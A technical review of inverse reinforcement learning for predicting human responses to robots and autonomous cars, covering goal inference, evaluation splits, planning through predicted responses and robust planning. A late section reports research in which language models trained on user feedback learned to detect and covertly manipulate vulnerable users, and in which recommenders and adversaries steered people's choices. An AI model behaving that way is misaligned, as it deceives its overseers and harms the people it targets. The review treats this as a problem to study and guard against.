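A robot working beside someone often needs to know which object the person is reaching for, and the exact path matters less. The usual approach fits a model of movement toward each possible goal $g$ and applies Bayes' rule to $s$, the part of the movement seen so far:

$$P(g\mid s)\;\propto\;P(s\mid g)\,P(g).$$

When a model is used to infer a person's goal, only the ratios between the likelihoods $P(s\mid g)$ affect the probabilities it gives to the goals. Suppose a person is reaching for the left of two equally likely cups. Model A gives the movement a probability of 0.020 if the goal is the left cup and 0.018 if it is the right one. Model B gives 0.010 and 0.002. Model A predicts the movement better, with a log-loss of 3.9 against 4.6, perhaps because it describes the smoothness of human reaching more accurately. But smoothness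 is much the same for both cups, so it does little to identify the goal. Model A gives the correct cup a probability of only 53%, while Model B gives it 83%.

Gaurav and Ziebart (2019), in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, describe this as a mismatch between what the fit maximises and what the application needs. They fit the weights to the likelihood of the goal instead, with the gradient

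$$\nabla_\theta\log P(g\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\log P(s\mid g)-\sum_{g'}P(g'\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log P(s\mid g').$$

The sum cancels any change in the weights that makes the movement equally more likely under every goal. However, the problem is no longer concave, so a search may stop at an inferior solution, and the fitted weights may not match the observed moments. Gaurav and Ziebart start the search from the ordinary maximum-entropy fit. Starting from zero or from random weights led to very similar results.

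The method was tested on recordings of 18 people who steered a Baxter robot's arm toward hanging balls by moving their own arms in front of a depth camera. Each person made 60 reaches. The balls hung in different places from those in the training data. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Part of the movement seen | Nearest ball | Weights fitted to movements | Weights fitted to goals |
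|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 40% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 35.7% |
| 60% | 58.6% | 64.3% | 92.8% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gain comes in the middle of the movement, when a robot still has time to use the prediction. The size of the gain is uncertain because all but one of the percentages below 100 are close to multiples of 1/14, which suggests that they come from far fewer than the 1,080 recorded reaches.

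In two of the experiment's three steering modes, the robot helped to guide the arm. The model used the arm's position as evidence, so some of that evidence may have come from the robot's help rather than from the person, which is the feedback problem that arises in shared control. The published accuracies do not separate the modes.

### Which encounters to hold out

A moment that the fit did not use tests a model better than one it did, because the fit forces the moments it uses to match. For example, the delay-only model implies 0.33 conflicts per encounter, but the recorded rate is 0.20. Checking the fitted moments on new records from the same machine policy is hardly a better test. In a second batch of 100 encounters, the delay-only model would again predict the mean delay correctly, apart from sampling error, and would again be badly wrong about both waits and nudges.

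The simplest split holds out encounters at random. If the same drivers appear in both parts, the score is weak evidence of how well the model predicts new drivers, so holding out all of a driver's encounters is better. Holding out later days can reveal changes in behaviour over time. Both of these splits are worth doing, but neither tests the prediction the designers need most, which is how people will respond to a machine that acts differently.

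The two rival models of the merge show why. They use different features but predict the same 10% and 60%, so their log-loss is identical on any new drivers and days, however often the machine nudges, as long as its two actions stay the same. But in 20 encounters with the slower nudge, the model that uses delay and conflict predicts that about one driver would yield, while the model that ignores delay predicts 12. If the first model is right, its log-loss in those encounters is about 0.21 and the second's is 0.89.

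Designers who have run several versions of a machine can fit the model to data from all but one and test it on the version they left out. They should assign versions to people at random. If one version ran only in a different city, a failed prediction could be due to the city's drivers as easily as to the machine.

The log must also record what the machine did, which may differ from what its planner proposed. *CARE* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that carries a load while a person leads the way. Safety software can alter a command before the robot executes it, and the person responds to the robot's actual motion by walking on, slowing or waiting. The controller therefore makes a separate prediction for each candidate action, based on the command the robot would execute after any such change. If safety software had turned 10 of 50 planned nudges in the merge into waits, the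 yield rate for nudges calculated from the plans would be 50% instead of the true 60%.

*Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2023) reports a test that holds out the machine's policy. In its mobile game, a bot plays a travel agent promoting a hotel. The bot has seven scored reviews of the hotel and sends the player the text of one. The player then decides whether to go, and earns a point for choosing a good hotel, defined as one with an average score of at least 8, or for avoiding a worse one. A greedy bot always sends the best review, while an honest bot sends the best review if the hotel is good and the worst if it isn't. Another bot chooses according to whether the player accepted its last offer.

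The data set contains 87,000 decisions by 245 people, each of whom played ten-round games against six of 12 bots. The researchers trained their predictor on people who had played one set of six bots and tested it on other people playing the other six. This was harder than predicting responses to familiar bots. To improve the predictions, they added simulated games in which artificial players, who follow rules of thumb and improve with practice, faced bots drawn from a set of 1,179 simple strategies. This raised accuracy by 7.1% on the hardest 15% of cases. The result suggests that training on a wide range of machine policies helps even when the people are simulated, though the simulated people need to resemble real ones in some respects. The predictor does not assume a reward function, so the experiment did not test whether fitted reward weights would have carried over to the new bots.

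### Taxi drivers and people handling objects

The taxi study by Ziebart and colleagues remains one of the larger tests of maximum-entropy IRL on real people. It used 7,403 test trips, but the drivers were not responding to a machine's actions. The researchers also tested a fastest-route model and two other methods of learning from the same drivers.

| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability of the route |
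|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | none |
| Boltzmann choice at each turn | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy over routes | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The last two models differ by only 1.5 percentage points in the distance matched, but the geometric mean probability of the actual routes was nearly three times as high under the maximum-entropy model. One reason is that the Boltzmann model chooses turn by turn, which makes a route's probability depend on where roads branch. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them share their first street. The Boltzmann model gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, whereas the maximum-entropy model gives each a third. The maximum-entropy model would be only slightly better for making a single best guess of a driver's route, but more useful for estimating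 the probability that the driver will use a particular street.

The paper's text describes the log-probabilities in the last column as those of training routes, but the table caption describes them as those of withheld routes. The researchers discarded about 30% of the recorded trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They split the data by trip rather than by driver, so the test shows that the weights apply to new journeys by much the same drivers.

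Monfort and colleagues tested their model of hand movements on 63 movements held out from the household videos, again with no robot. Given the true start and end of each movement, the model identified the activity correctly in 80.9% of cases after seeing a fifth of the movement, 84.1% after three-fifths and 90.4% after four-fifths. The rise from 80.9% to 84.1% is a difference of two movements. When the model also had to infer where each movement began and ended, accuracy fell to 66.7%, 76.1% and 77.8%.

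Some of this success came from context. The researchers combined the movement model with two simple sources of information: how far away each possible target was and how often one activity follows two others. Using both sources gave the lowest log-loss. The activity frequencies alone predicted poorly, with a log-loss of 4.54, but adding them improved the movement model. An analyst should therefore test the simple predictors alone as well as the full model, to see how much the fitted reward contributes.

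Monfort and colleagues also compared their accuracy with that of a conditional random field, which assumes no reward and had reached 86.0% on complete movements. The comparison was uneven because Monfort and colleagues had dropped one category of activity, merged another with the activity that followed it, and split a third in two. Gaurav and Ziebart later reported higher accuracy on the same videos by fitting to goals, for example 90.1% after three-fifths of the movement. But their figures for the older method are identical to those Monfort and colleagues published, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same movements.

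### People responding to people

Pedestrians who avoid one another are closer to the designers' problem, since each person's movement depends on someone else's. Kretzschmar and colleagues used two data sets of people walking, neither of which included a robot. For the first, they recorded four people for an hour as they walked between newspaper articles they had to read and memorise, which produced 81 encounters. The second contained 71 encounters among three to five pedestrians at a hotel entrance.

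The researchers fitted each model on four-fifths of the encounters and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been tested. They compared their maximum-entropy model with an earlier version of it and two standard models. The social forces model treats pedestrians as particles attracted to goals and repelled by obstacles. The reciprocal velocity obstacles model has each walker choose a velocity that avoids collisions, assuming that others will also help avoid them. All the models received every pedestrian's true final position, which a robot in a corridor would not have. The maximum-entropy model had the smallest errors in position over the next four seconds on both data sets, and also matched the average features most closely. Kretzschmar and colleagues acknowledge that comparing features favours their method, because the others are not designed to match them.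 In the first data set, the same four people also appear in all five parts.

Ten people then watched animations and judged whether each came from human walkers or an algorithm. They labelled 79% of the real recordings as human, along with 68% of the maximum-entropy model's animations, 40% of its predecessor's and 35% of the social forces model's. This test measures whether the movement looks natural, so a model could do well by producing plausible walks that differ from what people would do in that situation.

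In further trials, a robotic wheelchair met real pedestrians, but the researchers presented these trials as demonstrations and did not score the predictions. In one trial, a pedestrian insisted on passing an obstacle on the side to which the model had given a lower probability, and the wheelchair changed its plan. A numerical comparison with a conventional path planner used recordings of two pedestrians, whose paths did not change in response to the simulated robot. Neither the trials nor the comparison measured how accurately a model learned from people predicts their response to a wheelchair.

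Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson, in *Predicting Human Reaching Motion in Collaborative Tasks Using Inverse Optimal Control*, recorded two people standing side by side in a shared workspace and placing coloured balls on pegs. They learned a cost function from one person's reaches, with features for smoothness and for 16 distances between the two bodies. They then predicted each of seven reaches from its true starting and final postures, using a cost function fitted to the other six.

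The error score aligns the two movements in time before comparing them, so it ignores whether the hand arrives early or late, which a robot sharing the space would need to know. The error was 31.0 with the learned costs, 34.1 with hand-set costs that ignored the partner, and 65.0 with hand-set costs that gave every distance the same weight. Most of the accuracy therefore came from describing smooth reaching, and modelling the response to the partner added little for these movements.

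The researchers had also supposed that people adapt to a partner by repeatedly replanning. Adding replanning to the model raised the average error over seven ordinary reaches from 31.0 to 35.3, but reduced the error from 52.9 to 44.9 in an eighth reach, which they selected because the partner got in the way. An average over routine encounters can hide the benefit of modelling a response, so analysts should score encounters with strong interaction separately. These eight reaches, only one of them difficult, are too few to show how large that benefit is.

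Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2016) studied more pairs in *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning*, and no longer supplied the final posture, only a region that the hand had to reach. They report that their method beat the baselines in most cases, and that replanning helped when the partners' movements interfered significantly. The method also beat the baselines when predicting the movements of a person sharing the workspace with a robot. This test is more relevant than the others because the training data came from pairs of people, and the researchers had warned in their first paper that people might be afraid of a robot and keep farther away from it than from a human partner. The robot trial shows that a model learned from pairs of people can still be useful, but it does not compare responses to different robot policies.

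### Predictors without a reward

A neural network can predict people's responses without modelling what they want. Schmerling, Leung and colleagues (2017), in *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, trained one for two cars that must swap lanes within 135 metres. The network first samples a general pattern, such as braking or accelerating, and then a sequence of actions that fits it. Its predictions depend on the history of the encounter and on the other car's movement over the next 1.5 seconds. Designers can replace that movement with a driverless car's plan.

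The training data came from 1,105 trials in a driving simulator, with 19 pairs of people and no machine driving. The researchers cut these into overlapping pieces, which gave about 77,000 examples. Allowing several distinct patterns of behaviour slightly lowered the log-loss on trials kept for validation. The researchers then let people drive against a car that planned with the model. They described a few of these encounters but did not measure how well the model predicted the drivers' responses, and they did not test a maximum-entropy reward model on the same data.

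Schmerling and colleagues give two reasons for not modelling a reward. Their network needs no assumption about drivers' motives, and it can use earlier behaviour to detect, for example, an impatient driver. A standard reward model depends only on the current state, so the analyst would have to add that history by hand. But they acknowledge that their approach needs more data and has no basis for predicting behaviour in situations the data do not cover.

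Conditioning on the other car's next 1.5 seconds also brings back the problem that causal conditioning avoids. That car's human driver was reacting to the first driver, so the car's motion contains evidence of what the first driver did. A model can score better on more trials between people by using this evidence, so only a test with the machine acting can show how much the predictions depended on it.

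Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented a more general predictor, Centaur, in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained a large language model on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than specialised cognitive models did. It also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure, which is a harder test than new participants alone. Since Centaur reads a description of the task in words, designers could in principle describe a new machine policy to it. But success in psychology experiments is only indirect evidence about how drivers respond to a nudge, so designers would still have to test Centaur on encounters with their machine.

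The designers' choice of model should depend on how much data they have. Suppose the machine has 20 versions of the nudge, each causing a different delay. A table of frequencies estimates 20 separate yield rates, while the reward model estimates two weights. In large samples, the extra log-loss due to estimation is roughly the number of estimated quantities divided by twice the number of encounters. With 100 encounters, that is about 0.10 for the table and 0.01 for the reward model. If the reward model's form is slightly wrong, and this adds 0.03 to its log-loss, the table becomes more accurate after about 300 encounters. The table cannot predict the yield rate for a twenty-first version. A neural network can, but its accuracy depends on whether it has learned how delay affects yielding.

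A reward model does not always predict best when data are scarce, as Waugh and colleagues found with the students deciding whether to enter a market. None of the studies of real drivers, pedestrians or reaching hands described here compares a maximum-entropy reward model with a modern neural predictor on the same people under a changed machine policy. Designers with several versions of a machine could make that comparison by fitting both kinds of model to data from all versions but one and scoring them on the remaining version. They could then repeat the test with smaller samples.

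## Choosing the machine's actions with the model

A planner can use the response model to choose the machine's action by averaging the reward for each action over the predicted responses. Suppose the merging machine gains 10 units whenever a driver yields, loses 5 whenever a driver refuses a nudge, and gains nothing when it waits and the driver goes. If the model predicts that the driver yields with probability 0.10 when the machine waits and 0.60 when it nudges, the expected reward is 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 for waiting and 0.60 × 10 − 0.40 × 5 = 4.0 for nudging, so the machine nudges.

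### Planning through the response

A real car can combine steering and acceleration in countless ways, so its planner cannot list the options. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, solve one optimisation inside another:

$$\mathbf u_R^*=\arg\max_{\mathbf u_R} R_R\big(x,\mathbf u_R,\mathbf u_H^*(\mathbf u_R)\big).$$

For each candidate plan $\mathbf u_R$, the inner optimisation finds $\mathbf u_H^*(\mathbf u_R)$, the driver's best response under the driver's own reward $R_H$. The program then scores the plan and the response together by the car's own reward. The car executes only the first step of the best plan, observes what the driver does, and plans again. Replanning can correct a wrong prediction if there is still time, but a car already halfway into a lane may have no good options left.

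To improve a plan, the program needs to know how the driver's response changes when the plan changes. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, derives this from the fact that the gradient of $R_H$ with respect to the driver's actions is zero at the driver's optimum. It must remain zero as the plan changes, which gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf u_H^*}{\partial \mathbf u_R}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2R_H}{\partial \mathbf u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2R_H}{\partial \mathbf u_H\,\partial \mathbf u_R}.$$

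For example, suppose a car moves into the lane by $r$ and the driver slows by $h$. The driver's reward falls by $h^2$ for the lost speed and by $(r-h)^2$ for being too close. The two second derivatives are −4 and 2, so the formula gives ½, and the driver slows by half a unit for each unit the car moves in. The program adds the effect of this slowing on the car's reward to the direct effect of the car's movement, and adjusts the plan until small changes no longer raise that reward.

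This planner uses only the driver's most probable response, and Sadigh names planning with probabilities as a next step. At the merge, the most probable response to a nudge is to yield, so a planner of this kind would ignore the 40% of drivers who refuse and value the nudge at 10 instead of 4.0.

### Influencing drivers

Sadigh learned the driver's reward from one person's demonstrations in a driving simulator, among automated cars that followed fixed routes. The features covered distance from the road's edges and the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and closeness to other cars. The car's reward was similar, and in the experiments she added a term for what the driver did.

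| Term added to the car's reward | What the planner did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the driver's speed | Merged in front of the driver | Drove more slowly |
| Reward for the driver moving left, or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved further to the rewarded side |
| Reward for the driver crossing a junction first | Backed up slightly | Crossed first more often |

Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres. The planner chose to back up, which looks like a courteous signal, only because this made crossing safer for the driver, who was then predicted to go. According to Sadigh and colleagues, the car also merged in front of people only to reach its goal faster.

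Ten people with at least two years' driving experience then drove in the simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. All three effects were statistically significant compared with a car whose reward lacked the added term (p < 0.001 for each). Drivers' speeds moved in the intended direction but did not match those of a simulated driver who followed the model exactly.

The comparison changed the car's objective, so it shows that a car can slow people down by pulling in front of them. It does not show how much the learned reward contributed, since a simple rule to pull in front might have worked as well. Ten people in a simulator, who risk nothing in a collision, are also a weak basis for predicting behaviour on a road. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) later reported that planning that accounts for how people respond to the car was more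 efficient than treating them as moving obstacles.

### Testing whether the driver is paying attention

A single reward function cannot describe both attentive and distracted drivers. Sadigh therefore gave the car a probability $b(\theta)$ for each type of driver, which it updated by Bayes' rule, using the exponential model for the likelihood of the driver's actions. She made the distracted type by reducing the learned weights on avoiding collisions. The car's objective then included a bonus for reducing uncertainty:

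$$\lambda\big(H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})\big)+r_R,$$

where $H$ is entropy and $\lambda$ sets the value of information. A car with this objective nudged toward the next lane, braked in front of the driver or inched into a junction, because attentive and distracted drivers would respond differently.

Eight people drove in the simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Over all conditions, the car's estimated probability that the driver was attentive averaged 0.66 when drivers were attentive and 0.34 when they were distracted. Active probing identified the driver's state significantly better than passive observation. When drivers were distracted, the car usually backed off, for example by returning to its own lane.

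Averages of 0.66 and 0.34 still leave much doubt about any one driver. Sadigh also reports that the car's ordinary reward did not always keep it safe while it was probing. In some cases it came dangerously close to the other car, collided with it or left the road.

### Handing over a mug

A machine can also influence people in ways that serve their own goals. *Implicitly Assisting Humans to Choose Good Grasps in Robot to Human Handovers* (Bestick, Bajcsy and Dragan, 2017) studies the short-sighted people described earlier, who take a mug with whatever grip is most comfortable at the handover before putting it on a shelf. The robot assumes they will choose their grip this way, and holds the mug so as to minimise their total discomfort across the handover and the placement.

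Suppose the robot holds the mug so that the most comfortable grip at the handover causes the person 1 unit of discomfort there and 8 at the shelf. Another grip causes 2 units at each point, but a short-sighted person does not choose it. If the robot turns the mug so that this second grip becomes the most comfortable at the handover, the total discomfort falls from 9 units to 4.

The benefit depends on knowing what the person finds comfortable. In *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, by Bestick, Pandya and colleagues, the robot learns each person's preferences by offering objects in different positions and observing which grips the person chooses. The robot and the person are meant to have the same objective in a handover, so a modelling mistake usually causes some discomfort, whereas in traffic the objectives differ and a mistake can cause a crash.

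### Getting people to reveal their goals

Probing a driver takes time away from the task, but a robot can sometimes learn about a person while helping. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, steer people toward "critical decision points", which are situations where people with different goals would act differently. They score a situation $s$, after a history $h$, by

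$$M(s,h)=\sum_{i<j}D\big(\bar\pi_i(\cdot\mid s,h),\,\bar\pi_j(\cdot\mid s,h)\big),$$

where $\bar\pi_i$ gives the probabilities of a person's next action under goal $i$, and $D$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. While a cook is fetching ingredients that salad and stew have in common, the score for those two goals is low. Once everything is on the counter, the cook must put the kale into either the bowl or the pan, and the score is high.

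The robot plans several moves ahead, alternating its own actions with predicted human ones. It prefers actions that are useful for many recipes and lead the person to make informative choices. When the robot does the steps that many recipes share, the person is left with the steps that reveal the recipe.

In simulations with 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average, this method added 0.70 unnecessary steps. An adaptation of Sadigh's information-gathering method added 7.02, and a method that inferred goals without steering people added 11.0. The adapted method often took actions that were informative but useless for the recipe. A version of the new method that ignored earlier actions added 9.46 steps, so using those actions accounted for much of the improvement.

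Ghose and colleagues also tested a hide-and-seek game in which a robot steered its opponent toward places where the next turn would reveal the opponent's intended route. In simulation, this strategy caught the opponent faster than two others in all four environments. In trials with physical robots, it took 27 time steps on average, and the others took 24 and 39 steps longer.

The simulated people followed policies from the set the robot had to choose from, and a researcher played the human in the physical trials. The method also assumes that people make no mistakes and keep the same goal. The results therefore show how well the planning works when the response model is nearly right, which is what is most in doubt with real people.

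### A hard push

Suppose the designers add a third action to the merge, a hard push that doubles the conflict if the driver goes. Under the fitted weights, a driver would now lose 5.2 units by going and still lose 2.2 by yielding, so the model predicts that 95% of drivers yield. If a driver refuses to yield, the situation is much more dangerous than before, and the machine loses 50 units.

| Action | Predicted yielding | Predicted return |
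|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10% | 1.0 |
| Nudge | 60% | 4.0 |
| Hard push | 95% | 7.2 |

The planner chooses the hard push. But if only 70% of drivers really yield, the hard push returns −8. It is better than the nudge only if more than 90% yield.

The records are compatible with drivers yielding to a hard push about 70% of the time. Suppose 30% of drivers are not looking and always go, while the rest follow the exponential model and yield to 14% of waits and 86% of nudges. Drivers overall then yield to 10% of waits and 60% of nudges, as observed. Nearly all the attentive drivers would yield to a hard push, but the others would still go, so the total would be about 70%. The original model treats every refusal as a choice that a larger threat can change.

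Planning is harder than prediction because the search looks for actions with high predicted returns, and a predicted return can be high because the model overestimates it. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this "the optimizer's curse" in 2006. Suppose 20 manoeuvres are all really worth 4.0, and the model's estimates have independent errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will on average be 5.9. With 200 manoeuvres it will be 6.7, so a more thorough search leads to a larger overestimate. When the errors are larger for unusual actions, the search also tends to select unusual actions.

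Ordinary tests can easily miss the problem. If one in 100 test encounters had been a hard push, predicting 95% instead of 70% would have raised the average log-loss by only about 0.003. Once the planner has the machine push hard every time, the same error occurs in every encounter and the increase is 0.34.

### Why matching moments does not help

The moment guarantee does apply to the machine's old policy. In the records, the machine's payoff is 5 times the delay minus 5 times the conflicts, or 5 × 0.70 − 5 × 0.20 = 2.5 per encounter. Every response model that matches those two moments gives this figure, regardless of how it represents drivers' motives.

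The moments contain no information about hard pushes, because the old machine never made one. Drivers could yield to all of them or to none without changing the recorded averages, so the return could be anywhere from −50 to 10. The worst-case guarantee on log-loss doesn't narrow this range, since it covers only the old machine policy. The 95% prediction comes entirely from treating the weights as preferences and assuming that twice the conflict is twice as bad.

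Even if the designers had recorded a few hard pushes, matching the overall moments would not ensure an accurate prediction for each action, as the delay-only model showed. A planner needs that accuracy because it compares actions.

### Staying near recorded actions

The simplest remedy is to choose only among actions that people have already met. Here this rules out the hard push, and the machine nudges for a return of 4.0. A softer version subtracts a penalty for departing from the old machine policy:

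$$\max_{\pi_R}\;E_{\pi_R}[R_R]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_R\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is infinite for an action the old machine never took, so the penalty also excludes the hard push. For recorded actions, it favours common ones, for which the designers usually have more data.

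A machine that uses only familiar actions can't discover better ones. If 95% of drivers really would yield, staying with the nudge gives up 3.2 units per encounter. The restriction also doesn't account for changes in how often the machine acts. A machine that always nudges is using only a familiar action, but drivers who choose before seeing the nudge may come to expect it.

### Planning for the worst plausible response

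Robust planning considers a range of response models and chooses the action with the best worst-case return. With 100 encounters, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 82% to 99% for the probability that a person yields to a hard push. At the lower end, the hard push returns −0.5. The same calculation gives 1.9 for the nudge, so a robust planner chooses the nudge.

This protection disappears as the records grow. With 10,000 encounters of the same kind, the interval narrows to between 94.6% and 95.9%, and the robust planner chooses the hard push, which still returns −8 if 30% of drivers are not looking. Interval estimates cover chance errors in the weights but not errors in the form of the model, so designers should also include different kinds of model, such as one with inattentive drivers.

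Sadigh tested how much error in a learned reward a driving plan could tolerate. She assumed that the true reward of any trajectory differed from the learned one by at most $\delta$, then searched for the human driver's actions that were worst for the car while still being optimal under some reward in that range. The actions that qualify are those whose learned reward is within $2\delta$ of the best. In simulation, a lane change remained safe up to $\delta=0.11$, but a junction crossing failed at $\delta=0.025$. She estimated the error from 100 comparisons between trajectories and set $\delta$ at 0.1, so the lane change passed the test and the junction crossing failed.

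The test is useful for checking plans that look safe only because the model expects the driver to cooperate, but its result depends on the errors it allows. At the merge, yielding to a nudge is better for the driver by only 0.41 units, so an error of about 0.2 would make refusing optimal. For the hard push, the margin is 3.0 units, so the error would have to be 1.5. The hard push therefore looks safer than the nudge, because the test allows for moderate errors in the driver's preferences but not for a driver who isn't looking.

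### Collecting trial data

The most direct way to find out how people respond to an action is to try it. In 50 hard pushes, about 48 drivers should yield if the original model is right, and about 35 if 30% are not looking. A few dozen trials would show which of these is closer to the truth, but on a road they might cause 15 severe conflicts. Trials in a simulator harm nobody, though people may drive less carefully there because they know nobody can be hurt.

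Designers could instead increase the push gradually. For a push 20% harder than a nudge, the original model predicts 72% yielding and the model with inattentive drivers predicts 65%. Telling the two models apart would take nearly 200 trials, because their predictions differ less for a smaller change. Designers running trials on a road therefore have to choose between a few dangerous encounters and many safer ones.

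Trials may also show that the machine should respond differently to different drivers. If it could identify the inattentive 30% perfectly, wait for them and nudge the others, it would earn 5.5 units per encounter and cause conflict in 10% of encounters instead of 40%. Pushing hard at the attentive drivers instead of nudging them would earn 6.8. But if the machine misclassified one in ten drivers of each type, the hard push would earn 4.7 and the nudge 4.9. Sadigh's results suggest that the error rate can be higher than that, so a machine that relies on estimates of attention should choose actions whose consequences are tolerable when those estimates are wrong.

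### Steering people against their interests

A response model can be dangerous even when it is accurate, because the planner optimizes whatever objective its designers choose, including one that harms the people it steers.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) demonstrated this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple task, used reinforcement learning to train an "adversary" against this simulated person, and then tested the adversary on real people. Their response model did not assume a reward, but they otherwise used the same method of planning through predicted responses.

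In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options to earn rewards. The adversary decided when each option would give a reward, but had to assign the same number of rewards to both. By timing the rewards, it got people to choose its target option about 70% of the time. In a second task, people had to respond to some symbols but not others, and the adversary ordered the symbols so that people made nearly a quarter more errors. In a third, people invested money with a partner who decided how much to return. One adversary learned to maximise its own earnings and another to make the two parties' earnings more equal, and both were effective.

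These results show that a learned model can be used to steer real people despite its errors. However, the tasks were short and artificial, and the adversary closely controlled what people saw. A car at a merge has much less control, while an online service that chooses what people see every day may have more.

Such a service may also change what people want, which Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) study in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A system trained to maximise long-term engagement has an incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. Suppose a varied selection gets 60 clicks per 100 recommendations every week. A narrow selection gets 40 for the first ten weeks, then 90 for the next forty because it has changed the user's tastes. The narrow selection averages 80 over the fifty weeks, so a system that plans a year ahead chooses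 it, while one that plans a week ahead chooses the varied selection.

Carroll and colleagues use past interactions to learn how users' preferences change, then predict the shifts a new recommender would cause. They penalise departures from a set of "safe" shifts, such as those that would occur without the system's interference. In simulations, this avoided manipulative behaviour while still engaging users. Designers have to decide which shifts count as safe, and real users' preferences are harder to check than simulated ones.

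The problem can arise even if designers don't build an explicit response model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An average over all users would hardly show this, so designers need to examine outcomes for the people who are easiest to influence.

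If preferences change, it is also unclear which ones the machine should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight possible objectives, which differ in how they weigh the preferences people hold at different times. Each objective either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

### The case for benign influence

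A machine that shares a road with people cannot avoid influencing them. A car that waits at a merge until the lane is empty holds up everyone behind it. Dragan notes that cars which treat people as obstacles may never merge or may get stuck at four-way stops. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh (2020) argues that accounting for this influence can make driving more efficient and, in many settings, safer. In one of her examples, the car decides not to merge because the other driver seems distracted.

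A machine can also influence people's beliefs to help them understand what it is doing. Dragan describes a robot arm that exaggerates its movement to the right so that an observer can tell sooner which of two objects it is reaching for. On a larger scale, Sadigh reports traffic simulations in which some automated cars took longer routes to relieve congestion. The average travel delay was a quarter of the delay in the worst outcome when everyone chose routes selfishly.

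Whether an influence is benign depends on how it affects the person, which the planner's objective may not include. Turning the mug reduces the person's discomfort, and backing up at a junction gives the other driver the right of way. Merging in front of someone only to slow them down doesn't benefit them, though it may be justified if it prevents a crash. The two rewarded options in Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's task offered no comparable benefit, and the steering would probably have failed if people had known how the adversary timed the rewards.

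One safeguard is to penalize the machine for the harm its actions do to other people. According to the fitted weights, and treating the randomness in drivers' choices as reflecting real reasons, a nudge leaves the average driver 1.8 units worse off than a wait does, and a hard push 2.3 units worse off. If the penalty is $k$ units for each unit a driver loses, the machine still chooses the hard push when $k$ is below about 2.7 and waits when it is above that. Because the penalty is calculated with the same response model, it repeats that model's mistakes. It does little to discourage the hard push in particular, because the model predicts that almost everyone will yield and that there will therefore be few conflicts.

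The penalty also leaves out any dislike of being pushed that is the same whether the driver yields or goes. Such a dislike doesn't affect the driver's choice, so it can't be inferred from the records. Designers can ask drivers about it instead, for example by having them compare encounters in a simulator, including some where the machine tried to force its way in but didn't delay them.

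## Revising the model while people adapt

Suppose the drivers in the original 100 encounters were all meeting the machine for the first time. If they then meet it every morning, they learn what it does. They may discover, for example, that the machine always brakes in time when a driver refuses a nudge, so refusing is only half as unpleasant as they had feared. Their preferences haven't changed, but only 29% of them now yield to a nudge, compared with 60% in the records. The nudge's value to the machine falls from 4.0 units to −0.65, so the machine would do better to wait.

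An analyst who refits the model without allowing for these new beliefs gets a conflict weight of −1.30 instead of −2.60, although drivers want the same things as before.

People can also avoid a machine. *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others* (2026) compared robots that showed participants different amounts of consideration, and found that people came to avoid a robot that repeatedly approached them without consideration. If the drivers who most dislike nudges start taking another road, those who remain no longer represent the drivers in the records.

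### Thirty-six encounters with the same car

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a car keeps its influence over a driver when it plans against a fixed model. The simulated car treated every encounter as new, assumed that the driver would make the best response to its plan, and earned reward for slowing the driver down without a collision. Participants earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. Each participant met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout.

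Forty-five people took part online. They watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or try to pass. Ten others drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals, after practising without the autonomous car until they consistently scored at expert level.

The car slowed people down at first, but the effect faded within 12 encounters. Online participants passed the car significantly more often in their last encounters than in their first (p < 0.001). The change was clear on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout, where people had rarely yielded to begin with. In all three settings, the in-person drivers got significantly farther along the road in their last encounter than in their first. Their average gain was large, about 1.1 standard deviations of the individual gains. According to Sagheb and colleagues, the online participants came to ignore the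 car's manoeuvres, while the drivers learned to anticipate and avoid them.

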